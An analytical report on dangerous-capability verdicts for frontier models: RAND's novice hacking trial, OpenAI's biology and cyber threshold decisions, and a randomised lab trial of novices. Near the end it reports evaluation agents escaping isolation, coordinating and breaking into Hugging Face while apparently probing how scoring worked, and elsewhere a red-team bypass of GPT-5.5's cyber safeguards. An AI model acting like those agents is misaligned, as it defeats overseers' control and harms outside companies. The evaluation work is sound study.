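A developer could cite the trial in support of a below-threshold verdict, though the trial was not a formal verdict itself. Two different claims might follow from it. The narrow one is that the chatbots of August 2025 did not enable most novices to complete the harder attacks. Nothing in the re-test contradicts this claim, but it is out of date because it no longer describes the chatbots a novice can buy.

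The broad claim is that the models of August 2025 could not bring these attacks within a novice's reach with any publicly available tool. It is unresolved whether this was wrong when made. The most useful test, in the top right cell, would run GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 on the same challenges, with the same simple prompts, inside an agent that was public in 2025. If the old model solved the harder challenges and a novice could have supervised the agent, the broad claim was wrong when made. If the model failed after a serious effort, it would be more likely that the claim was true when made and became outdated later, although a failed test would again give only a lower bound on the model's ability.

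If an old model succeeded only inside an agent released in 2026, a claim limited to 2025 tools would still hold. The re-test cost so little that money is hardly an obstacle to running this test, but outsiders can run it only while developers still offer the old models.

If novices did well in a test of the new models as chatbots (the bottom left cell), the newer models would account for much of the improvement. But that test would not show what the old models could have done as agents, so it could not decide whether the broad claim was wrong when made.

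### What 2025 models did as agents elsewhere

Results on other challenges give some idea of what the missing test might show. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* covers a mid-to-late 2025 study in which the security companies Irregular and Wiz gave standard security tools to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND also used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in its trial. The agents solved nine of ten challenges modelled on real incidents. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* explains that each challenge pointed the agent to one website with a flaw to find and exploit, and that an experienced human tester had solved them all beforehand.

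This makes it quite likely that 2025 models running as agents would have solved at least some of RAND's challenges. It is less clear whether they would have solved the harder chains, which may have required more steps than an attack on one website.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gives a less impressive picture of agents from that year. It describes 23 contests between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4, in which each team attacked the other's system and defended its own. Teams gained initial access in 28.3% of the 46 deployments, and only one took full control of a target. Most often, neither team captured anything. However, the agents' task was harder than RAND's challenges because the targets were defended.

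The general rate of progress suggests that the newer models account for part of the improvement. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would have grown about 2.4-fold in the six months from August 2025 to February 2026. AISI tested the models as agents throughout, so the estimate excludes any gain from replacing a chatbot with an agent. This implies that a 2025 agent should have managed tasks roughly 40% as long as a 4.6-generation agent could, which might or might not have been enough for RAND's harder chains.

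The agent column also covers a wide range of tools. In *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark run by the security company Wiz, the same model scores substantially better or worse depending on which of two agent scaffolds it uses. A failure with one scaffold would therefore be weak evidence about the old models' abilities.

Some evidence suggests that the difference between chatbots and agents matters less in practice. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted* reports that the company found no correlation between how dangerous account holders were and whether they used Claude Code, a chat window or direct access to the model. But the study covered only people Anthropic had caught, and nobody had assigned them tools at random. A skilled attacker may do well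 with a chatbot even though RAND's novices could not.

To separate the effect of the agent from that of the person's role, researchers would have to randomly assign people to supervise an agent or to work with a chatbot built on the same model. Contests so far only approximate this. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a 72-hour competition in which 73% of 120 teams using supervised agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits RAND's suggestion that AI helps weaker participants most. However, teams chose their own category, and those able to set up an agent may already have been stronger.

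*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a design closer to what is needed. Participants in a 24-hour university competition were given an AI assistant, while autonomous agents attempted the same new challenges. Adding novices who supervise those agents would show how much the result depends on the person.

### Passive targets and defenders with AI

RAND's targets had flaws to exploit, and nobody was trying to detect or stop an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues think that exercises with such passive targets may be close to saturation, meaning that AI solves nearly all of them and they no longer separate strong models from weak ones. They recommend tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. These tests are more expensive to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

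Solving every RAND challenge therefore doesn't show that an agent can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Automating such operations is one of two ways to reach OpenAI's High threshold for cyber. The re-test bears more directly on the other, automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities, but success on exercises doesn't establish that the agent could do the same with flaws that matter in real operations. RAND thinks it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Such novices used to need a more skilled programmer to write the malicious code even for a known flaw, and Claude Code can now write it on request.

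Refusals may not hold these novices back for long. Users can strip the safeguards from a model with public weights and run it privately. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that one such model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow hacking tasks. On a long simulated attack, it did only about as well as the older Opus 4.5.

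AI also helps defenders, and RAND points out that attack-only tests don't measure this. In the contests between Claude Sonnet 4 teams, agents detected flaws in their own systems in 60.9% of deployments and patched them in 54.3%, about twice the rate at which they broke into their opponents' systems. These figures show that an attacker's success on an undefended target overstates the danger to a defender who uses the same model. They don't prove that AI favours defence, because finding a flaw in one's own system may be easier than exploiting one in someone else's.

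Testers have since made the targets harder but have not added the defenders RAND asked for. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network in every completed run, despite its automated protection. No person or AI system responded to the intrusions, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

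## OpenAI's 2025 verdicts on help with biological weapons

An AI agent can carry out a hacking exercise for a novice, but a person still has to do laboratory work by hand, so a model that knows a great deal about viruses may be of little use to a beginner. In three system cards from 2025, OpenAI assessed how useful its models would be to such a person. In February and April, it concluded that the models were below its High threshold for biology. In July, it treated a new model, ChatGPT agent, as High, although scores on the company's standard tests had hardly changed.

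Evidence from outside OpenAI is mixed. OpenAI's o3, the main model in the April verdict, outscored most expert virologists on a test of practical knowledge. But in a real laboratory, novices given o3 and similar models completed the main set of tasks no more often than people without AI.

### From deep research to ChatGPT agent

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web at length and writes a report. It ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (25 February 2025) rated the feature Medium for chemical and biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The next level, High, meant giving novices meaningful help with such a threat. OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of this level and expected them to reach it soon.

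OpenAI also consulted experts who had used deep research a little. They thought it would not fully enable an average novice to create a biological threat. Their opinion was weak support for the verdict, since a model can give a novice meaningful help without fully enabling them to create a threat.

OpenAI released the finished o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April and judged them under its revised Preparedness Framework. In the framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. In the system card for the two models, OpenAI (2025) reported that its Safety Advisory Group had placed both below High, and repeated the February warning almost word for word. OpenAI explained briefly that the models could help experts with planning, but that the risk was limited because experts already know so much.

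ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July. It combines deep research with the ability to use a web browser and run code. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated the safeguards for a High model as a precaution.

Four tests appear in all three system cards. The first consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a threat. The second has 350 multiple-choice questions, supplied by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The third has 108 questions that ask the model how to fix published laboratory procedures with a serious error added. The fourth covers tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up only by doing the work or by knowing people who do it. OpenAI ran many of these tests on "helpful-only"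 versions of its models, which it had trained to answer even dangerous requests.

| Test | Human scores | Deep research, February | o3, April | ChatGPT agent, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions | None given | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | Average 40% | 55% as released, 62% without safety training | Above 40% | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models |
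| Errors in procedures | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | 28% | 43% at best, later revised to below 42% | Highest of the models tested, but below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | 68% to 72% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |

By April, two of these tests were no longer much use for telling a safe model from a dangerous one. OpenAI thought the long written questions were close to saturation, and even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the average human on the virology questions.

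### What changed in July

The repeated tests don't explain why OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent differently from o3. ChatGPT agent was no better than o3 at the virology questions. It led on the procedures test partly because o3's best score fell from 43% to below the median expert's after OpenAI did more to remove answers that models could have found online.

OpenAI's stated reason was that small gains add up. Its earlier models were already just below the threshold, so a further improvement that looked minor by itself could take a model over it. This is sensible, because a company that compares each model only with the previous one might never see a jump large enough to act on. But the argument doesn't establish where the threshold is. It would have equally justified treating o3 as High in April or waiting until the next model.

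The new evidence came mostly from outside testers. Eight people from SecureBio tried ChatGPT agent and found it better than o3 on tasks that required combining many sources, and roughly as good on other tasks. Its clearest gain was on ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, where it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. A different model of equal ability would probably do somewhat better than o3 on those questions. Even without that bias, a model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get at least four of the ten right about one time in twenty. ChatGPT agent scored below o3 on two other sets of questions, but the product had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after a single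 short burst of reasoning, so those scores are weak evidence of what it could do when working normally.

SecureBio's specialists were more worried by what they found when they used the model freely. Two virologists spent about ten hours with it and found that it could handle several parts of a complicated request in one go and point to information in obscure publications. SecureBio thought a malicious user would find the model's ability to gather and analyse many sources particularly useful.

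OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to test a helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its answers to knowledge questions as about equal to an expert's, but found it less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most. They thought an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills and judgment, and that some of the model's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars. They were most concerned about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

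These opinions give some support for caution, but they are also consistent with the model being below the threshold. The experts rated how much they thought other people would benefit. None of the tests OpenAI reported measured how novices performed.

### The case against the April verdict

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' testing, objected that OpenAI had not explained how o3's results supported the company's conclusion or which results would have changed it. The model did well on the long written questions and matched or beat the experts on the other three tests. He thought the scores suggested that o3 might well have the dangerous capability, and certainly didn't rule it out.

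He was right about the missing explanation, but his summary overstated the scores. o3 scored below the expert consensus on both tests that had one, and the July correction erased its narrow lead over the median expert on the procedures test. It did outscore the average human on virology questions and four in five experts on tacit knowledge.

However, falling short of the consensus score is a poor reason to think a model is below High. That score is a demanding standard, while the threshold concerns novices. If good advice is what a novice lacks, a model that advises as well as one capable expert could help a great deal. The April results would be evidence of low capability only if OpenAI had given some reason to think that a model must beat a consensus of experts before novices benefit.

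OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered him publicly. The closest it has come is the July system card, which explains the change of classification but still gives no biology test score that would mean a model had reached High.

### o3 against expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) made the April verdict look weaker within weeks. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with academic partners. Its 322 multiple-choice questions cover practical laboratory problems, and 57 expert virologists helped develop them, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

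eWeek reported that experts who could use the internet averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8%. It did better than 94% of the virologists, even though they answered questions chosen to suit their own specialities. Older models also beat the experts' average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its version of October 2024, scored 33.6%.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, o3 had already done so by April 2025.

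The experts' median estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. These estimates are judgments that can't be checked against a record of such epidemics. But they show that, before o3's result was known, biologists regarded a score like this as a warning sign.

Still, the VCT measures what a model knows. Its developers left out explicitly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results on part of the test, warns against reading the score as a measure of whether a model can carry out misuse from start to finish. With a score of 43.8%, o3 also got more than half of the questions wrong. An expert may spot a bad answer and ask again, but a novice may lose a week acting on it.

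### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested novices directly in an eight-week randomised trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half of them studied a biological subject.

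Both groups could use the internet. One group, of 77 people, could also use current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 people could not use AI, including AI summaries in search engines. This comparison was fairly close to the one in OpenAI's threshold, which measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions on how to reach them. Five harmless tasks modelled parts of the work needed to make a virus. The main outcome was success at three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

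Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference between the groups means very little. The true success rate could plausibly have been from about 2% to 13% with AI, and from about 3% to 14% without it.

The other results were more favourable to AI. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, on 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step than of the group without AI.

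To get a more sensitive estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Modest harm, no effect and a more than twofold improvement were therefore all possible, though the estimated probability of at least some benefit was 86%. Multiplying the per-task figure by itself does not give a valid estimate for several tasks in a row. For the three core tasks together, the same model put success at 1.32 times as likely with AI, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned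 in advance.

The transcripts help explain the gap between the trial and the VCT. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They had more trouble with the DNA task, where models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first orders sooner, but got the order right no faster than the other group. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because beginners learn more from watching a procedure than from reading about it.

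Some participants also used the models badly. About 40% never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. But participants who used AI more did not do better on the cell-growing task, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. All participants had four hours of training in using AI, but a more skilled user might have got more help from the same models.

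Forecasters expected existing models to help novices in the trial far more than they did. This was the opposite of the error in the earlier survey, where forecasters had expected models to take years to match a top team of virologists on the VCT. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result beforehand. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Both errors would make sense if people treat knowledge of laboratory work and success in the laboratory as nearly the same thing.

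### What the conflict says about o3

The VCT and the trial don't directly contradict each other. The VCT tested o3 without a novice or a laboratory, whereas the trial tested novices in a laboratory with a choice of models, so nobody can separate o3's contribution from the other models'. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text that participants generated with AI, and GPT-5 became available partway through the trial.

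Participants in the trial could use o3 and also models from other companies, some of them released later. If the whole collection gave novices only modest help, o3 alone probably gave no more, so the trial can still be used to check the April verdict. It is better evidence about that verdict than any of OpenAI's four test scores, because it studied the people the threshold is about and the tests did not.

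The trial is still weak evidence, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the main outcome, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They also supplied the materials and the laboratory, presented the work as separate tasks and simplified some of them. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps, and the trial did not measure how much AI would help with any of that.

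A larger trial also wouldn't settle how much help counts as meaningful, because OpenAI never said. If the true figure were exactly 1.4 times per task, one reader could call that meaningful and another negligible. Parry and colleagues' forecasters give some idea of the scale. When they imagined a future trial in which AI raised success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. But OpenAI didn't define its threshold in such terms, so no one can say after the fact which number it had in mind.

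The April verdict is best classed as unresolved. The published test scores did not support it, because a model well above the threshold could have received the same scores. The trial later made the verdict more plausible but did not confirm it. OpenAI may have been right for reasons it never adequately explained.

### Was the July classification too cautious?

The trial gives some reason to think that treating ChatGPT agent as High was a false alarm. Its results can be turned into a rough estimate. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that mid-2025 models tripled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, and a 50% chance that they made no difference. If the models did triple the odds, the trial had a 27% chance of missing it. If they made no difference, it had at least a 95% chance of finding nothing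 significant. After an insignificant result, the probability of a tripling becomes

0.5 × 0.27 / (0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

If AI doubled the odds of success, the trial had a 64% chance of missing the effect, and the same calculation leaves a reader who began undecided with about a 40% probability of a doubling. The actual result was slightly stronger evidence against a benefit than "insignificant" suggests, because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. But the combined analysis of all five tasks pointed towards a small benefit. The trial therefore gives an undecided reader reason to be fairly doubtful about a tripling, but much less reason to dismiss a doubling.

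The published list of models in the trial doesn't include ChatGPT agent. The trial is still relevant to it, because SecureBio found that it was about as good as o3 on many tasks. But its main advantage was in finding and combining information from many sources, which could matter most for planning and obtaining materials, and the trial covered neither. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case or what models could do with additional tools, which ChatGPT agent had.

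OpenAI had to decide in July, seven months before the trial's results came out, and a decision can be sensible at the time even if it turns out to be a false alarm. A 22% chance of a large effect could be a good reason to add safeguards if the possible harm is great enough, though it would be a poor basis for stating that a model is dangerous. In the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues, experts estimated the yearly risk of a major epidemic if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. They put it at 1.25% without new protections, and at 0.4% with measures against tricking models into giving dangerous answers and compulsory screening of customers who order synthetic genetic material. These estimates explain why a developer might accept many false alarms to avoid one serious miss, although the scenario is far more extreme than anything seen in the trial and one company's safeguards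 are only part of the protection.

OpenAI could have made its precaution easier to check by stating how likely it thought ChatGPT agent was to be above the threshold and what result would lead it to relax the safeguards. Without those statements, even if a later trial found little benefit, someone could still claim that ChatGPT agent might have been different.

No laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models seems to have been published. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a repeat in 2026 to find a 7% success rate with AI, rising to 11% in 2030. The figure could rise faster. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer mistakes of the kind the models made on the DNA task, and novices may also become better at using AI. A repeat would come closer to testing the July classification if it included an agent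 with web access and made participants plan their own orders.

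## OpenAI's cyber verdicts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI started treating its models as High in biology in July 2025 but judged them below High for cyberattacks until February 2026. On 18 December 2025, it still placed the best hacking model it had released below High. Less than nine months later, on 1 September 2026, it classified a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cyberattacks.

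OpenAI published results from the same three hacking tests for most of the models in between, so readers can check whether a new verdict came from new evidence or from a different reading of much the same evidence.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a model for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) that it had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. Each had required finding advanced flaws to exploit, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice. OpenAI associated one test with each of these three skills.

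The first test was a set of professional-level public capture-the-flag exercises, scored on whether the model solved each one within 12 attempts. The second, CVE-Bench, asked the model to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI used this test to measure consistency, so it scored the model on single attempts. The third, Cyber Range, placed the model in simulated networks, and the model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

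OpenAI considered excellent results on all three tests necessary for a High verdict but not sufficient, partly because nobody defended the simulated networks. Missing one threshold was therefore enough to keep a model below High, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max missed the thresholds on the capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench. GPT-5 had failed all four Cyber Range scenarios that OpenAI reported for both models, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed them all, plus two of four new ones.

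Irregular found no such gain. The model solved 26 of its 41 hacking challenges, compared with 29 for GPT-5, and none of the six hardest, compared with one for GPT-5. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The margin of error on a comparison this small is about 20 percentage points, so the gap of three challenges could easily be chance, and the result is also compatible with a modest improvement.

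A likelier reason for the conflict is compaction, a feature that lets the model condense its earlier work and continue when its working memory fills up. OpenAI credited compaction with much of the improvement on its own tests, where it let the model fill its memory up to ten times. Irregular had access to the feature but too little time to experiment with it properly, and OpenAI acknowledged that fuller use could have raised the scores. However, METR tried compaction on its own tasks and found no significant benefit in the time it had.

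Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives another reason to doubt the zero out of six. The leading public models' average success rate on the company's hard challenges was near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributed the rise to better scaffolds as well as better models. The average mixes several models and set-ups, so it isn't a direct comparison, but it makes weak elicitation seem a more likely explanation for a complete failure in November. Irregular still thought these models fell short of fully autonomous break-ins.

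OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against classifying the model as High. It also told the company's leaders to make the cyber tests harder, invest faster in safeguards, and keep making sure outside testers could draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

### GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025

A month later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and judged it below High too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gave the same reason as before, a lack of consistency. The model had OpenAI's best score so far on the capture-the-flag exercises and did slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on CVE-Bench. But on Cyber Range it passed eight of eleven scenarios, one fewer than its predecessor, and it passed one of the eight by a route the designers had not intended. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking passed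 seven.

Irregular's results changed much more than OpenAI's. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max averaged 37% on simulated network attacks and 41% on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 79% and 80%, even though Irregular left out the easy challenges. Irregular also switched on automatic compaction and set the model to its highest reasoning effort. Nobody published a run of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with those settings, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the model itself.

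One outside result still supported the verdict. GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of the tests in Irregular's second set, CyScenarioBench, which require a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages and recover when something goes wrong. The model was apparently good at separate parts of an attack but poor at combining them.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, High as a precaution

On 5 February 2026, 49 days after the previous verdict, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described it as the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the classification as a precaution.

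The scores improved less than the change in verdict suggests. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag exercises and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench problems three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. If OpenAI kept its December threshold, and GPT-5.2-Codex also scored about 87% in December, then about three successes separated GPT-5.2-Codex, which failed the consistency test, from GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed it.

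The clearest change was on Cyber Range, where the pass rate rose from 53% to 80%. OpenAI had added four harder scenarios, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of them, while both earlier Codex models failed all four. Earlier models had solved one of those two only when OpenAI gave them a crucial piece of technical information, which GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need. It also passed ten of the eleven older scenarios, which included two that OpenAI had added in December. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed nine of the eleven.

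The table counts OpenAI's scenarios in this way and adds two outside tests: CyScenarioBench and The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

| Model | OpenAI's cyber verdict | 11 older scenarios | 4 newer scenarios | CyScenarioBench | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | 9 | 0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | 8 | 0 | None solved | Not reported |
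| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | 10 | 2 | None solved | Not completed |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | High | 10 | 1 | 5 of 11 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | 11 | 3 | 7 of 11 | 1 of 10 attempts |

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as "materially similar" to the GPT-5.2 models and its High classification as a conservative choice. The new model scored 86% on network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but slightly lower than that model on finding and exploiting flaws. It too solved none of the multi-stage attacks. Small differences in these scores call for caution, because Irregular had reported 79% for GPT-5.2-Codex on network attacks in December, using a different set-up.

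OpenAI's reasoning was nonetheless consistent. In November and December it had described strong results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High. Passing all three therefore didn't show that a model was High, but it removed OpenAI's main reason for saying that it wasn't. A small change in the evidence was enough to change the verdict because it crossed a line that OpenAI had drawn in advance.

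OpenAI's public statements were less consistent. Fortune (2026) quoted chief executive Sam Altman calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's "first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence of this. A later test that found the model below High would refute Altman's statement but not the announcement.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, High but below Critical

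After February, the question was whether a model had reached Critical. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking and then GPT-5.5 as High. To rule out Critical for GPT-5.5, it added a much harder test called VulnLMP, in which the model searched for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. The model had a large computing budget and pursued many lines of investigation in parallel. A separate system checked whether apparent discoveries were real security problems.

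GPT-5.5 kept these searches going for several days and found credible memory flaws. It sometimes gained partial control over what the program did, but it never produced a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, the model's weakness was judgment, and it struggled to decide which leads deserved a lot of effort and to turn a crash into something an attacker could use. OpenAI treated the results as important evidence that the model was High and also as evidence that it was below Critical.

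This was a better basis for a below-threshold verdict than OpenAI had in November. The test resembled the feared event much more closely, the budget was large, and a working attack on a hardened target would clearly have counted against the verdict.

Outside evidence for a High verdict had also become much stronger. GPT-5.5 solved all of Irregular's single-skill challenges and seven of its eleven multi-stage attacks. Its average success rate on the multi-stage attacks was 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4, and the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. Irregular now thought the model might remove some bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws, which is almost the wording of OpenAI's High threshold. It also thought the model's poor ability to stay hidden (its operational security) still limited it in real attacks.

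AISI's results, which OpenAI published in the same system card, were similar. On expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded within five attempts 90.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error overlap. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had done. AISI judged that this might mean GPT-5.5 could attack small company networks with weak security on its own, once someone had given it access.

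That description falls short of the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's threshold, so AISI's result did not by itself establish High. It was also weak evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability. GPT-5.5 failed on a separate simulation of an industrial control system, but its performance was still improving at the largest budgets allowed, 50 million tokens for single tasks and 100 million for networks. Specialists at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with GPT-5.5 on hacking tasks.

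Once a developer accepts that a model is High, its safeguards matter more than the exact classification. After six hours of expert effort, AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked, and that a private company was "grading its own homework". His complaint about the safeguards also applies to the capability verdicts, since OpenAI chose the tests and thresholds and made the final decision.

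The next family of models, GPT-5.6, came in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in cyber and below Critical, though it considered them a meaningful step up. Its reason was almost the same as for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete one on its own "under the conditions tested". OpenAI added that such tests could not capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools.

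### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI never gave Astra a below-Critical verdict. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It cited expert assessments and internal test results from the previous few days. On 1 September, after 25 days of further testing, it designated the model Critical.

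OpenAI based the first decision on results from a new model and the second on more tests of that model. The second decision was therefore a firmer claim than the February classification of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had made without definitive evidence.

OpenAI explained the September decision in slightly softer terms than its framework uses. The framework's wording is "without human intervention", while the announcement described a model that, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That description would still allow a person to choose the targets or intervene occasionally. OpenAI may only have been simplifying the wording for the public, but the difference affects what an outside tester would have to reproduce to confirm the classification.

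The below-Critical verdicts on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are overtaken.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between the GPT-5.6 verdicts and the Astra announcement, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. In August, after a brief independent investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation had communicated with each other although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

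OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presented the break-in and the evidence about Astra as separate developments. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the break-in, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI had classified its earlier systems no higher than High. If the agents ran on a released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, that model already had a verdict of High, which is below Critical. If they ran on another unreleased model, it may not have had a verdict.

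The break-in was a failure of control, as it is often described, and also evidence of capability. Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance, as distinct from inclination, which is what it tends to do unasked. Agents that successfully attack a real company must have been able to do so, whatever made them try. The break-in would therefore have been strong evidence against a verdict that their model could not carry out such attacks.

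It is compatible with a verdict of High, which already includes automated operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI had said since February that it couldn't rule this out.

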